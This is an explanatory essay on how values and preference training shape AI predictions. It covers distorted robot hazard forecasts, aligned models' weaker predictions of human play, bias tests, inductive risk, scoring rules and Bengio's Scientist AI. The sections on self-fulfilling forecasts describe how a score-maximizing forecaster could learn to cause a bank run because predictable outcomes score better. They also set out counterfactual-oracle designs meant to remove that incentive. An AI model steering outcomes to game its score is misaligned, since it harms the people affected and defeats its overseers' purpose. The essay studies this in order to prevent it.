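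Many ordinary tests would miss this damage, because the outcome the model rated most likely was still the right one about 95% of the time, almost as often as before. But in one case, it estimated the hazard probability at 36.7% when the true figure was 20%. The robot was supposed to push only if the hazard probability was at most 23%, a limit the researchers had set using the original model, so the retrained model would wrongly cancel that push. Overall, it wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, compared with 1.7% before. With a successful push scored at 100 points and a hazard at −300, it averaged 10.3 points per decision, compared with 13.4 for the model with the judge-aware loss.

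Changing the threshold removed most of this loss, but finding the new threshold required the data that the comparisons were supposed to replace. The loss also depended on which outcomes received the misplaced probability. Four of the 12 outcomes were hazards that were physically impossible, such as a cube that drops below the table and ends up on top of it. When the researchers removed these four and retrained the models, the models still assigned about 29 points of probability to outcomes that never occurred, but the average loss fell below one point per decision. When they kept all 12 outcomes and tripled the penalty for hazards, the distorted model sometimes did better than the judge-aware one, because its overestimates of hazards made the robot more careful.

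The experiment tested one simulated task, one kind of judge and one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It also left out DPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The optimum depends only on the true probabilities, the judge and the choice of candidates, so it would be the same for a larger model, though a larger model might not reach it. People who rate chatbots usually compare whole answers rather than possible outcomes, so the experiment doesn't imply a 40-point error in every aligned model. The judge-aware loss would also be hard to apply in practice, because engineers rarely know the exact rule that human judges follow.

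This distortion comes from treating "often wins comparisons" as if it meant "often happens". It differs from the one the mayor wanted because the judge has no favourite outcome, so replacing biased raters with honest ones wouldn't fix it.

### Predicting what people do

A model of a town has to predict the behaviour of people as well as water, and people often do things raters wouldn't recommend, such as bluffing, retaliating and rejecting reasonable offers. Shapira and colleagues suspected that training on raters' approval would make models worse at predicting such behaviour, so they compared 120 base models with aligned versions from the same developers.

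The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. In bargaining, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value over time. In persuasion, a seller who profited from every sale told a buyer whether each product was good. People also negotiated over a price and played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, each ten times in a row. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of a game up to a decision, and read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible choices. For each pair of models, they then checked which one's probabilities correlated better with what people chose, leaving out pairs in which neither model did well or either failed to give usable answers.

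| Setting | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated classic games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 to 22 in multi-round games. Aligned models won when people played a game only once, and when they chose between two gambles without an opponent. The same reversal appeared within the multi-round games. In the first round of bargaining, aligned models won 61 to 32, but from the second round onwards base models won 82 to 4.

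Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment makes models predict what people endorse instead of what they do. People often follow textbook advice when they choose once between two gambles, so an aligned model predicts those choices well. After several rounds of a game, people respond to how the other player has treated them, and textbook advice becomes a less accurate guide to what they will do.

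An awkward prompt format doesn't explain the aligned models' worse predictions, because base models still won by about five to one when both received plain text and when both received the aligned model's chat format. Explicitly asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the aligned ones either. General forgetting can't explain the results, since it would have made aligned models worse at one-shot games too.

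Selective forgetting could still explain the result, though. Further training might weaken a model's ability to continue a long, messy record of human behaviour while improving its answers to short problems that look like exam questions. Alignment also usually includes training on example answers, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of those examples from that of preferences. The 235 comparisons also aren't fully independent, because many of the models are closely related and all of them predicted the same people's decisions.

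The word "normative" also has two meanings here. Shapira and colleagues describe approved behaviour as cooperative and fair, but their direct evidence from one-shot games is that aligned models' predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which raters are unlikely to call cooperative. The win counts don't show whether aligned models learned what a good economics student would answer, what a kind person would do, or some of each.

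There is strong evidence that aligned models are worse than base models at predicting people in long interactions, at least for models whose weights are public. The evidence that human approval is the cause is weaker. The people in these games were also playing against AI opponents, although most didn't know it. A council predicting whether householders and farmers would keep an agreement about the relief gate would still have good reason to test a base model as well as an aligned one.

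### Bad deeds and bad grammar

Approval can also affect judgments that have nothing to do with morality. Words like "cruel" arguably both describe and condemn, but "grammatical" only describes, so a sentence should not be judged less grammatical because it describes a wicked act.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with 17 actions that ranged from very bad to very good. They wrote four versions of each, with different numbers of grammatical errors, so that morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences. One group of people rated the sentences for morality and another for grammar, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.05.

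Several models' grammar ratings were correlated with the morality of the sentence, at 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to the error-free sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult." It gave 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about using a "retirement saving" to pay for clean water in poor villages. Bad grammar, by contrast, hardly affected the models' moral ratings.

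The closed models that Cho and colleagues tested didn't show the effect for grammar, and neither did some open ones, such as Qwen3 32B. Model size made little difference, but models from the same family tended to give similar results, which suggests that something in how developers train them matters more.

A second set of sentences placed a cheap or expensive object in the background of each action, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. This set also affected some smaller closed models, including GPT-5.4 nano. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the actions and only 0.30 with the objects' prices. This result is harder to interpret because the models had to rate the economic value of a whole sentence, and someone could reasonably think that paying for a village's water supply has more economic value than the shoes the donor was wearing. Cho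 and colleagues compared these ratings with shop prices rather than with people's answers to the same question, so the question itself may have caused some of the apparent confusion.

They also looked for the cause inside three of the models. They subtracted each model's average internal activity on bad actions from its average on good ones to find a direction that represented moral value. They then reversed the model's activity along that direction while it rated other things. In Qwen2.5 7B, the grammar ratings moved closer to people's when they did this in the middle layers, and the correlation between economic ratings and prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the sizes of animals, didn't change consistently. The other two models gave similar results. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other judgments, rather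 than just correlating with them.

The base versions of the three models had the same overlap in their internal activity, so preference training did not introduce it. In Qwen2.5 7B, the overlap was about as strong before the further training as after, but in the other two models the further training changed it significantly. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap begins with ordinary text, where people use "good" for deeds, meals and sentences alike.

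*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) also found moral structure in base models. The internal directions for six moral themes, such as care, fairness and loyalty, had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, and the pattern appeared early in training. This similarity isn't itself an error, because moral themes are related, and the shared part might represent emotional tone rather than morality. But it does mean that a base model isn't value-free before preference training. It learned from text full of people's judgments, and next-word training doesn't separate what people claim from what is true.

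### Tests and rules for even-handed answers

Companies and governments have mostly tested language models for a different kind of bias, which is whether their answers favour one political side.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model marks an answer down if it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents political opinions as its own, covers one side more fully than the other or refuses to engage without a good reason. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't get a perfect score. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's everyday answers showed signs of political bias, partly because people rarely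 ask politically slanted questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models on 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model helps equally well with both. The scores, mostly for models that have since been replaced, were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. GPT-5, as a second grader, agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed with one another on 85%. Graders can agree and still be wrong, and according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

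The US government turned a similar idea into a purchasing rule. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them. The second principle therefore permits some disclosed bias and doesn't cover unintended bias.

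That December, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) listed the minimum that agencies should ask sellers for: a usage policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, including ones that use pairs of political prompts. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo in *Lawfare* for letting sellers evaluate themselves.

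The rules have since become less specific about ideology. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed a contract clause prohibiting "partisan or ideological judgments", according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). The version that took effect in October dropped that prohibition, FedScoop reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and the models must acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still test for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that this last phrase could mean very different things to different people, in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions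 clause*. The executive order remains in force.

### A neutral answer from a distorted model

Suppose the festival becomes a partisan issue. One party says the chance of a flood is 20%, the other says 5%, and the evidence supports 20%. A model that presents both parties' arguments equally well can pass a test of even-handedness, regardless of the probability it would forecast.

An accurate model might score lower on Anthropic's test, because the graders look for similarly strong evidence in the two answers and sometimes one side has better evidence. The test doesn't measure whether the facts are right, although Anthropic does want Claude to be factually accurate and recommends presenting several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

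Developers can also make answers more neutral without changing the model itself. Anthropic found that a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before a conversation starts, can noticeably affect its even-handedness. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left, and many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted. Such a prompt may be enough for a chatbot, but if a planner uses the same model without it, any distortion in the model's predictions will remain.

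Many distortions don't favour a political party. The robot model's probabilities for outcomes that never occur have no political direction, and a model that has learned to please everyone may be equally overoptimistic with liberals and conservatives.

Tests for political bias can find problems that fact-checking would miss. OpenAI points out that an answer can be slanted "even when individual facts are correct", for example because it leaves out what one side considers important.

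To check whether preferences distort forecasts, testers could adapt the paired method. They could give a model the same river records twice, once from a user who hopes the festival will go ahead and once from a user who hopes the council will cancel it, and see whether the forecast changes. If both users get 5%, the model has passed this test but its forecast is still wrong, and testers can find that error only by checking the record of floods.

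## Acting on predictions: the costs of error and forecasts that change outcomes

Suppose the testers find nothing wrong with the river model. It gives a 20% chance of a flood on festival weekend, and the evidence supports that figure. The council still has to decide whether 20% is high enough to cancel, which depends on how much worse a flooded festival would be than a needless cancellation. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued about whether such judgments come after the science or are part of it. Publishing the forecast creates another problem, because people may respond to it in ways that change what happens.

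### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments even in the most technical part of their work, when they accept or reject hypotheses, and not only when they choose which problems to study. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. For example, we want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

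Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". It affects any model that answers yes or no. If cancelling a festival costs €100,000 and a flood during it would cost €1 million, cancelling is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. A model that answers "flood" above 10% and "no flood" below it has those costs built in, even if its users never see them.

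Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The same evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. Any single verdict would be wrong for one of them, even if the scientist always used the doctor's stricter standard. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the vet and the doctor can each combine it with the consequences of their own decision.

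Jeffrey admitted that this looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without assigning them a probability. An AI system whose world model supplies the same probabilities to every planner is a much closer match.

### Does anyone have to accept the probability?

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and that accepting it takes another value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* revived Rudner's objection. She argues that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong and someone has to judge whether the chance of that is low enough, so estimating the uncertainty doesn't remove the need for a value judgment.

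For a single decision, though, a forecaster can include the doubt in the forecast. If the river model gives equal weight to a 10% and a 30% chance of a flood, its forecast is 20%. The expected cost of going ahead with the festival is €200,000, the same as if the model had put all its weight on 20%. The council can use the 20% without first deciding whether it is well enough supported. The extra doubt matters if the council can wait for more data, but the forecaster can include that too, by giving the range of forecasts the model might produce tomorrow.

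A network that turns gauge readings into "20%" also never weighs the strength of the evidence against the harm a mistake would do, but its engineers do when they decide that they have trained and tested it enough. They may reasonably demand more testing of a model that will control the relief gate than of one that will help people plan picnics. Rudner's argument succeeds here because the engineers must either release the model or not, however uncertain they are that it is ready.

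The same applies to what researchers say about the model. Kou (2024), in *From Model Performance to Claim*, points out that machine-learning researchers can't conclude with just a number such as 90%. They have to claim something about it, for example that their method beats earlier ones or will help with some social problem. Such claims persuade people to use the method, often in settings where its makers never tested it.

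Jeffrey raised another difficulty in a footnote. In Rudolf Carnap's theory of probability, logic alone fixes how far evidence supports a hypothesis, but only after someone has chosen a rule for calculating that support, and Carnap called the choice practical. This is the problem of the prior again, but a prior based on other rivers doesn't depend on how bad a flood would be.

### Judgments inside the data

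Douglas's own examples are harder for Jeffrey to answer, because they concern the evidence from which scientists calculate probabilities. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling too many doubtful slides healthy makes dioxin look safer than it is and leads to weak regulation, while calling too many cancerous leads to unnecessary regulation. Douglas thinks a scientist facing a doubtful slide should consider which mistake would be worse.

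A network trained on one group's labels would learn to predict how that group labels slides. Its probabilities might be well calibrated and still reflect the group's view of which mistake was worse. Another group's labels for the same liver slides would have produced different probabilities. So Rudner's conclusion can hold even for an AI that outputs only probabilities, if people gave yes-or-no answers to make its training data. Engineers can reduce the problem by asking several pathologists about each slide and recording that, say, three out of five saw a tumour. This preserves their disagreement, though it won't correct for caution they all share.

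In her handbook chapter *Values in Science*, Douglas limits the influence of values by distinguishing two roles for them. In a direct role, a value is a reason for a choice, as when a researcher rejects an experiment because it would make primates suffer. In an indirect role, a value only helps to settle how much evidence is enough. She accepts direct roles when scientists choose projects and methods, but only indirect roles when they interpret evidence, because otherwise wanting a drug to be safe could count as a reason to believe that it is.

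The mayor's 5% reflects a value in a direct role, so it is a distortion by preference. The 10% threshold for cancelling reflects a value in an indirect role. Kevin Elliott objected that it isn't clear whether Douglas's distinction is about the logic of an argument or about whether the consequences are intended. Douglas replied that it is about the logic. A more practical objection is that scientists' reasoning is often hidden, sometimes from themselves. Douglas suggests watching how they respond to new evidence. An engineer who recommends cancelling at low probabilities because people might drown will change the recommendation when the storm turns away, while one who just hates the festival will find another reason to cancel it. Testers can run this check more easily on an AI than on a person, because they can change one reading and ask again.

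### Choosing between alarms

Recent philosophy of machine learning finds inductive risk in the measures that engineers use to compare systems. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, discusses precision, the share of a system's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that it catches. The F-beta measure combines them:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

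A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall. Here are two invented alarm systems, tested over a period with 20 floods:

| | Cautious alarm | Quiet alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings given | 40 | 20 |
| Floods caught | 18 | 14 |
| Precision | 45% | 70% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Score with β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Score with β = 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The quiet alarm is better if $\beta$ is 1, and the cautious one is better if $\beta$ is 2. As Ratti points out, the choice can depend on how serious a missed case or a false alarm is. But the two alarms could be the same river model with different thresholds, and their probabilities would then be identical. In that case Jeffrey's reply works, because the council could keep the probabilities and leave the threshold to whoever has to act.

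Ratti also argues that machine learning can change what scientists aim for. Cancer biologists have traditionally wanted to explain how a disease works, but the models that classify tumours best are too complex to turn into such an explanation. Researchers who use them tend to put prediction first, and this changes which questions get answered.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the ideal explanation of what happens inside a neural network is inherently value-laden, because someone who only wants to monitor or steer the network may need less precision than someone with other goals. The premise is right, but how much precision someone needs doesn't affect whether an explanation is true of the network.

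### Hedging until nothing is left to risk

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, defends the ideal without relying on probabilities, which scientists often can't supply. He says the argument from inductive risk depends on advisers having to assert or deny plain hypotheses such as "dioxins cause cancer". They could instead say that the evidence doesn't rule out the hypothesis, give a range, or state what follows if one accepts a certain chance of error. If Douglas objects that a hedged claim may be wrong too, the adviser can weaken it further, until it is as certain as "coal burns" or "Africa is larger than Australia", which people rely on without worrying about inductive risk.

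Betz's main example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives the people who write its reports. The guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest, scientists barely understand a process, and authors can report that. At successive levels above that, scientists know whether a quantity will rise or fall, its order of magnitude, its range, the probability of an outcome, and finally a whole probability distribution. Authors are supposed to claim only what their level of understanding supports.

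This is a good reply to the idea that scientists have to risk being wrong, but making a claim safer also makes it less informative. For example, "A flood is possible this weekend" is almost certainly true, but it is of little use to the council.

Critics have focused on how advisers communicate their results. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the IPCC has to "translate" claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise revives Rudner's conclusion by examining the form in which advisers have to present their findings. The problem can arise in a flood bulletin with three colours. If amber starts at 15% and the forecaster's best estimate is "somewhere between 12% and 18%", choosing between green and amber means risking either understating or overstating the danger. An AI can avoid this by printing the range,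 provided that its readers know how to use it, but not if its output is a signal such as a siren, which can't convey a range.

*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends hedging for a different reason. It argues that a scientific claim can help justify a public policy only if shared standards support the claim, so hedging is appropriate when the unhedged claim depends on standards that many people reject. This is another reason for a model to state whose definition of "harm" it used.

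A range also leaves open how to act on it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) treats this as a problem of decision making with "partial identification", in which the data narrow the possibilities without singling one out. One well-known rule, minimax, is to choose the action whose worst case is least bad. If the range for the festival is 5% to 20%, the organizers' worst case is 20%, so they cancel. A firm that rents out pumps loses money if it brings extra ones to a dry town, so its worst case is 5% and it leaves them at the depot. Jeffrey disliked minimax because each person acts as if the world were as bad as possible for them in particular, which presupposes that nature is sensitive to human likes and dislikes. He allowed that it may sometimes be a wise rule for choosing actions. But if a world model used it to choose its forecasts, they would depend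 on what its users feared.

### The costs inside a score

Even a model that outputs only probabilities must be trained with some measure of how bad a wrong probability is. Engineers usually choose a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. Two common ones are the Brier score and log loss, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a flood and 0 for no flood. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and language models learn to predict the next word with it.

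Neither rule mentions the cost of a flood. But in 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that a proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of the costs of simple decisions. Each decision has a threshold $c$, and someone takes precautions if the forecast $p$ is above it. A needless precaution costs $c$, and a missed flood costs $1-c$. (With those costs, taking precautions is worthwhile exactly when the true probability is above $c$.) If $w(c)$ is the weight on decisions with threshold $c$, the total loss is

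$$\text{if it floods: } \int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc \qquad \text{if it stays dry: } \int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc$$

The first integral covers the decisions in which the forecast was too low to trigger precautions, and the second covers those in which it triggered precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. With the uniform weight $w(c) = 2$, the integrals equal $(1-p)^2$ and $p^2$, which is the Brier score. With $w(c) = 1/(c(1-c))$, they equal $-\ln p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$, which is log loss.

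The two sets of weights differ greatly near the ends of the scale. The log-loss weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and about 1,000 at a threshold of 0.1%, where a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The Brier weight is 2 at both thresholds. Log loss therefore penalizes a forecaster much more heavily than the Brier score does for treating a rare disaster as practically impossible.

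Suppose the true chance of a flood after heavy rain is 1%, while forecast A is 0.01% and forecast B is 5%. Moving patients upstairs would cost a hospital €2,000 and prevent €2 million of harm in a flood, so the hospital should move them if the chance of a flood is above 0.1%. Moving some cattle would cost a farmer €300 and save €10,000 in a flood, so the farmer should move them if the chance is above 3%. At the true chance of 1%, the hospital should act and the farmer shouldn't.

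| | Forecast A (0.01%) | Forecast B (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score above the best possible | 0.0001 | 0.0016 |
| Log loss above the best possible | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| Who makes the wrong decision | The hospital | The farmer |
| Average cost of that mistake | €18,000 | €200 |

A gets the better Brier score because 0.01% is closer than 5% to 1%, but B gets the better log loss because A's forecast is too low by a factor of 100, while B's is too high by a factor of only 5. Calling either of them "more accurate" without naming the score favors the hospital or the farmer over the other.

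The uniform weights don't make the Brier score neutral. They are uniform only because the costs in each of Schervish's decisions add up to 1. If we instead measured every cost as a multiple of the cost of a false alarm, the weights for the same Brier score would rise with the threshold.

### When the choice of score matters

If a model can learn the true 1%, the conflict disappears. Reporting 1% gives the lowest expected loss at every threshold, and therefore the lowest total whatever the weights are. With enough data and capacity, two engineers who disagree about the costs of flooding could train on different proper scores and end up with the same model. This supports Jeffrey's side and answers the common suspicion that a model must be biased because its training penalized some errors more than others.

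Real models have limited capacity, so the weights given to different errors can affect what they learn. Suppose a model forecasts floods at a school and on a riverside footpath, but can use the condition of the hills in only one of the two forecasts. The hills are wet half the time.

| | School | Footpath |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood when the hills are dry | 0% | 45% |
| Chance of a flood when the hills are wet | 2% | 55% |
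| Improvement in Brier score from using the hills | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Improvement in log loss from using the hills | 0.0070 | 0.0050 |

A model trained with the Brier score gives different forecasts for the footpath on wet and dry days, but always gives 1% for the school. A model trained with log loss identifies when the school is safe, but always gives 50% for the footpath. Both models are calibrated, and neither gives a false forecast because somebody wanted it. But the score determined which facts each model leaves out. That selection reflects someone's interests if they chose the score for how it penalizes errors, and is accidental if they just used the software's default.

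The council could do better by listing the decisions that people in the town face and weighting the thresholds accordingly. As long as every threshold gets some positive weight, the true probability remains the only forecast with the best expected score. The consequences of errors then have something like Douglas's indirect role, since they influence where a limited model is most precise without rewarding it for forecasting what people hope will happen. A score that subtracted points for forecasting a flood on festival weekend would not be proper, because a model could improve its expected score by giving a lower probability than the evidence supported.

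### Forecasts that make themselves true

All of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. That is true of a flood, but people can change their behavior in response to a prediction. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Machine-learning researchers now call a prediction that influences its own outcome "performative".

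Suppose a forecaster has to announce the chance of a run on the town's bank. If the announced figure is below 50%, most customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is 50% or more, they panic and the chance is 90%. Write $f(p)$ for the chance of a run after an announcement of $p$. An accurate announcement has to satisfy

$$p = f(p)$$

A probability that becomes accurate when announced is called a fixed point. This example has two, since announcing a 10% chance that a bank will fail makes the chance 10%, and announcing 90% makes it 90%. A forecaster who always announces either one in such situations will be perfectly calibrated, but if the forecast is always 90%, nine in ten banks will fail, partly because of the forecasts.

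The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, and the same expected log loss, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one. More evidence about the bank wouldn't help, since the evidence already supports each forecast on condition that the forecaster announces it. Nearly everyone would choose 10%, because bank runs are bad. Someone who had bet against the bank would choose 90% and could defend it just as well.

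Announcing a forecast is an action that someone has to choose, like any other action. Letting preference guide that choice doesn't distort the prediction, because both forecasts are consistent with the evidence.

If the response is reversed, no accurate forecast exists. When the forecaster announces less than 50%, the central bank does nothing and the chance of a run is 90%. When the forecaster announces 50% or more, the central bank lends money and the chance is 10%. Every announcement below 50% is therefore too low, and every other one is too high. This happens because the chance of a run jumps at 50%. If the central bank lent gradually more as the announced figure $p$ rose, so that the chance of a run was $f(p) = 0.9 - 0.8p$, an announcement of 50% would be accurate. Any response without jumps has at least one such fixed point, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square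 to the right side has to meet the diagonal.

The forecaster's world model can be correct even if no announcement would be accurate. If it treats the announcement as one of the actions it models, like opening the relief gate, it can correctly predict a 90% chance of a run after a low announcement and a 10% chance after a high one. These are interventional predictions. A planner can then compare the results, and the people who set its goal can take responsibility for the choice. But they can't expect the whole comparison to stay true if they publish it, because customers would react to that too.

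### Taking away the reason to steer

An AI might make this choice without anyone intending it to. If panic made a run 99% likely instead of 90%, announcing 99% would earn a better expected Brier score (about 0.01) than announcing 10% (0.09). A system that learned to make the best-scoring announcement would learn to cause the run, because the score rewards predictable outcomes whether or not they are good, and a run that is 99% likely is more predictable than one that is 10% likely.

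In the reversed case, announcing exactly 50% gives the lowest Brier score, even though it is 40 percentage points above the resulting 10% chance of a run. Announcing 49.9% scores almost as well, at 0.251 instead of 0.250, but raises the chance of a run to 90%.

Ordinary training on old records doesn't create this incentive, because the model's outputs can't change past events. Retraining on the results of its announcements can still lead it to one fixed point or the other. In the first bank example, if a model starts with a forecast of 20%, runs will occur 10% of the time, and retraining will move the forecast to 10%, where it will stay. A model that starts at 60% will end up at 90%. Neither model is trained to influence anyone, but its starting forecast, which might come from its prior, determines whether the bank is likely to survive. In the reversed example, the forecast will alternate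 between 10% and 90% for as long as the engineers keep retraining the model.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a design called a counterfactual oracle, an AI that only answers questions and gets no reward for influencing people with the answers. Occasionally, at random, a device hides the answer from everyone until the outcome is known, and the system is scored only on those occasions. Otherwise, people read the answer and the system's reward is fixed in advance. The system's best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads the prediction. The Scientist AI proposal aims for a similar independence from outcomes, called consequence invariance.

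If the chance of a run without any announcement is 20%, the oracle should answer 20%. This answer is unique and well defined in both bank examples, including the one that has no accurate public forecast. But it applies only if nobody sees it. If the forecaster publishes it, the chance of a run becomes 10% in the first example and 90% in the second. The design removes the incentive to steer the outcome but not the effect of the announcement, so a regulator who reads "20%" still needs a separate prediction of what publishing it would do.

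It also needs occasions when people actually go without the answer. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, a thousand questions produce only ten scores, too few to learn much about rare events. Hiding more answers would teach the oracle faster, but if it were forecasting floods, the town would get no warning on more nights. The guarantee also covers only one question at a time. An oracle that learned to maximize its score over many rounds could use the answers people read today to make the world easier to predict when it is next scored, so its designers must keep each round's reward independent of every other round.

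## A predictor designed to have no stake in outcomes: Scientist AI

Armstrong's oracle earns a reward for its forecasts, so its designers have to hide some answers to keep it from steering events. The Scientist AI proposal goes further, because the system's designers may not reward or penalize it in training for anything that happens after it gives an answer. The proposal comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and is the most explicit current attempt to separate understanding the world from wanting anything in it. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that people can't separate the two but a machine could.

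In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) think that AI systems acquire unintended goals from two kinds of training. Companies first train language models to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals, then reward the models for answers that raters like. Scientist AI avoids both kinds of training. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 5% chance that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

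Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor "honest" if its answers depend only on its data, its prior and the kinds of model it considers, and never on the effects those answers will have. A Predictor can be honest in this sense and still give wrong answers.

### One false claim, step by step

The Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared, which would explain why things fall on a flat Earth. A model trained to predict the next word learns to continue text like this. *The Scientist AI* describes a scenario in which people flood the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the sentence, and each additional copy of it would make the problem harder to fix.

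Scientist AI first puts the text through a step called contextualization, which produces two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. Anything else becomes a communication act, which records who said what, where and when. The website's claim becomes a record that the society made it on its FAQ page in 2025. That record is true even though the claim is false. Measurements of gravity, which give about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 m/s² at the poles, become factual observations.

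The truth of the claim then becomes a hidden variable. Whenever a record reports that someone made a claim, a component called the Explainer must include "the claim is true" among the possible reasons they made it. It can add other reasons, for example that the person was joking or copied the claim. The Predictor gives each reason a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities so that together they explain the records better. The Predictor therefore has to estimate whether claims are true even when nobody has measured the answer.

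Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a prior on all the records:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $P_0$ is the prior, $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records, $y$ is the statement in question and $x$ is whatever the question takes as given. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the society would publish its page with probability 99% if the Earth were flat and 90% if it were round. The page then multiplies the odds of a flat Earth by only 1.1. A thousand copies on other websites should barely change the odds further. But if the Predictor treated them as a thousand independent pieces of evidence, they would multiply the odds by $1.1^{1000}$, or about $10^{41}$. To avoid this mistake, the Predictor needs a good model of why people say things, as well as labelled sources.

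The gravity measurements count against the claim that the Earth is flat, because a flat Earth accelerating upward would give the same reading everywhere. With enough evidence of this kind, the Predictor should assign "The Earth is flat" a probability close to zero. It should still assign close to 100% to "A member of the Flat Earth Society will say that the Earth is flat." Bengio and colleagues call the first form factual syntax, and asking in that form is meant to get the Predictor's estimate of the truth instead of an imitation of what somebody would write.

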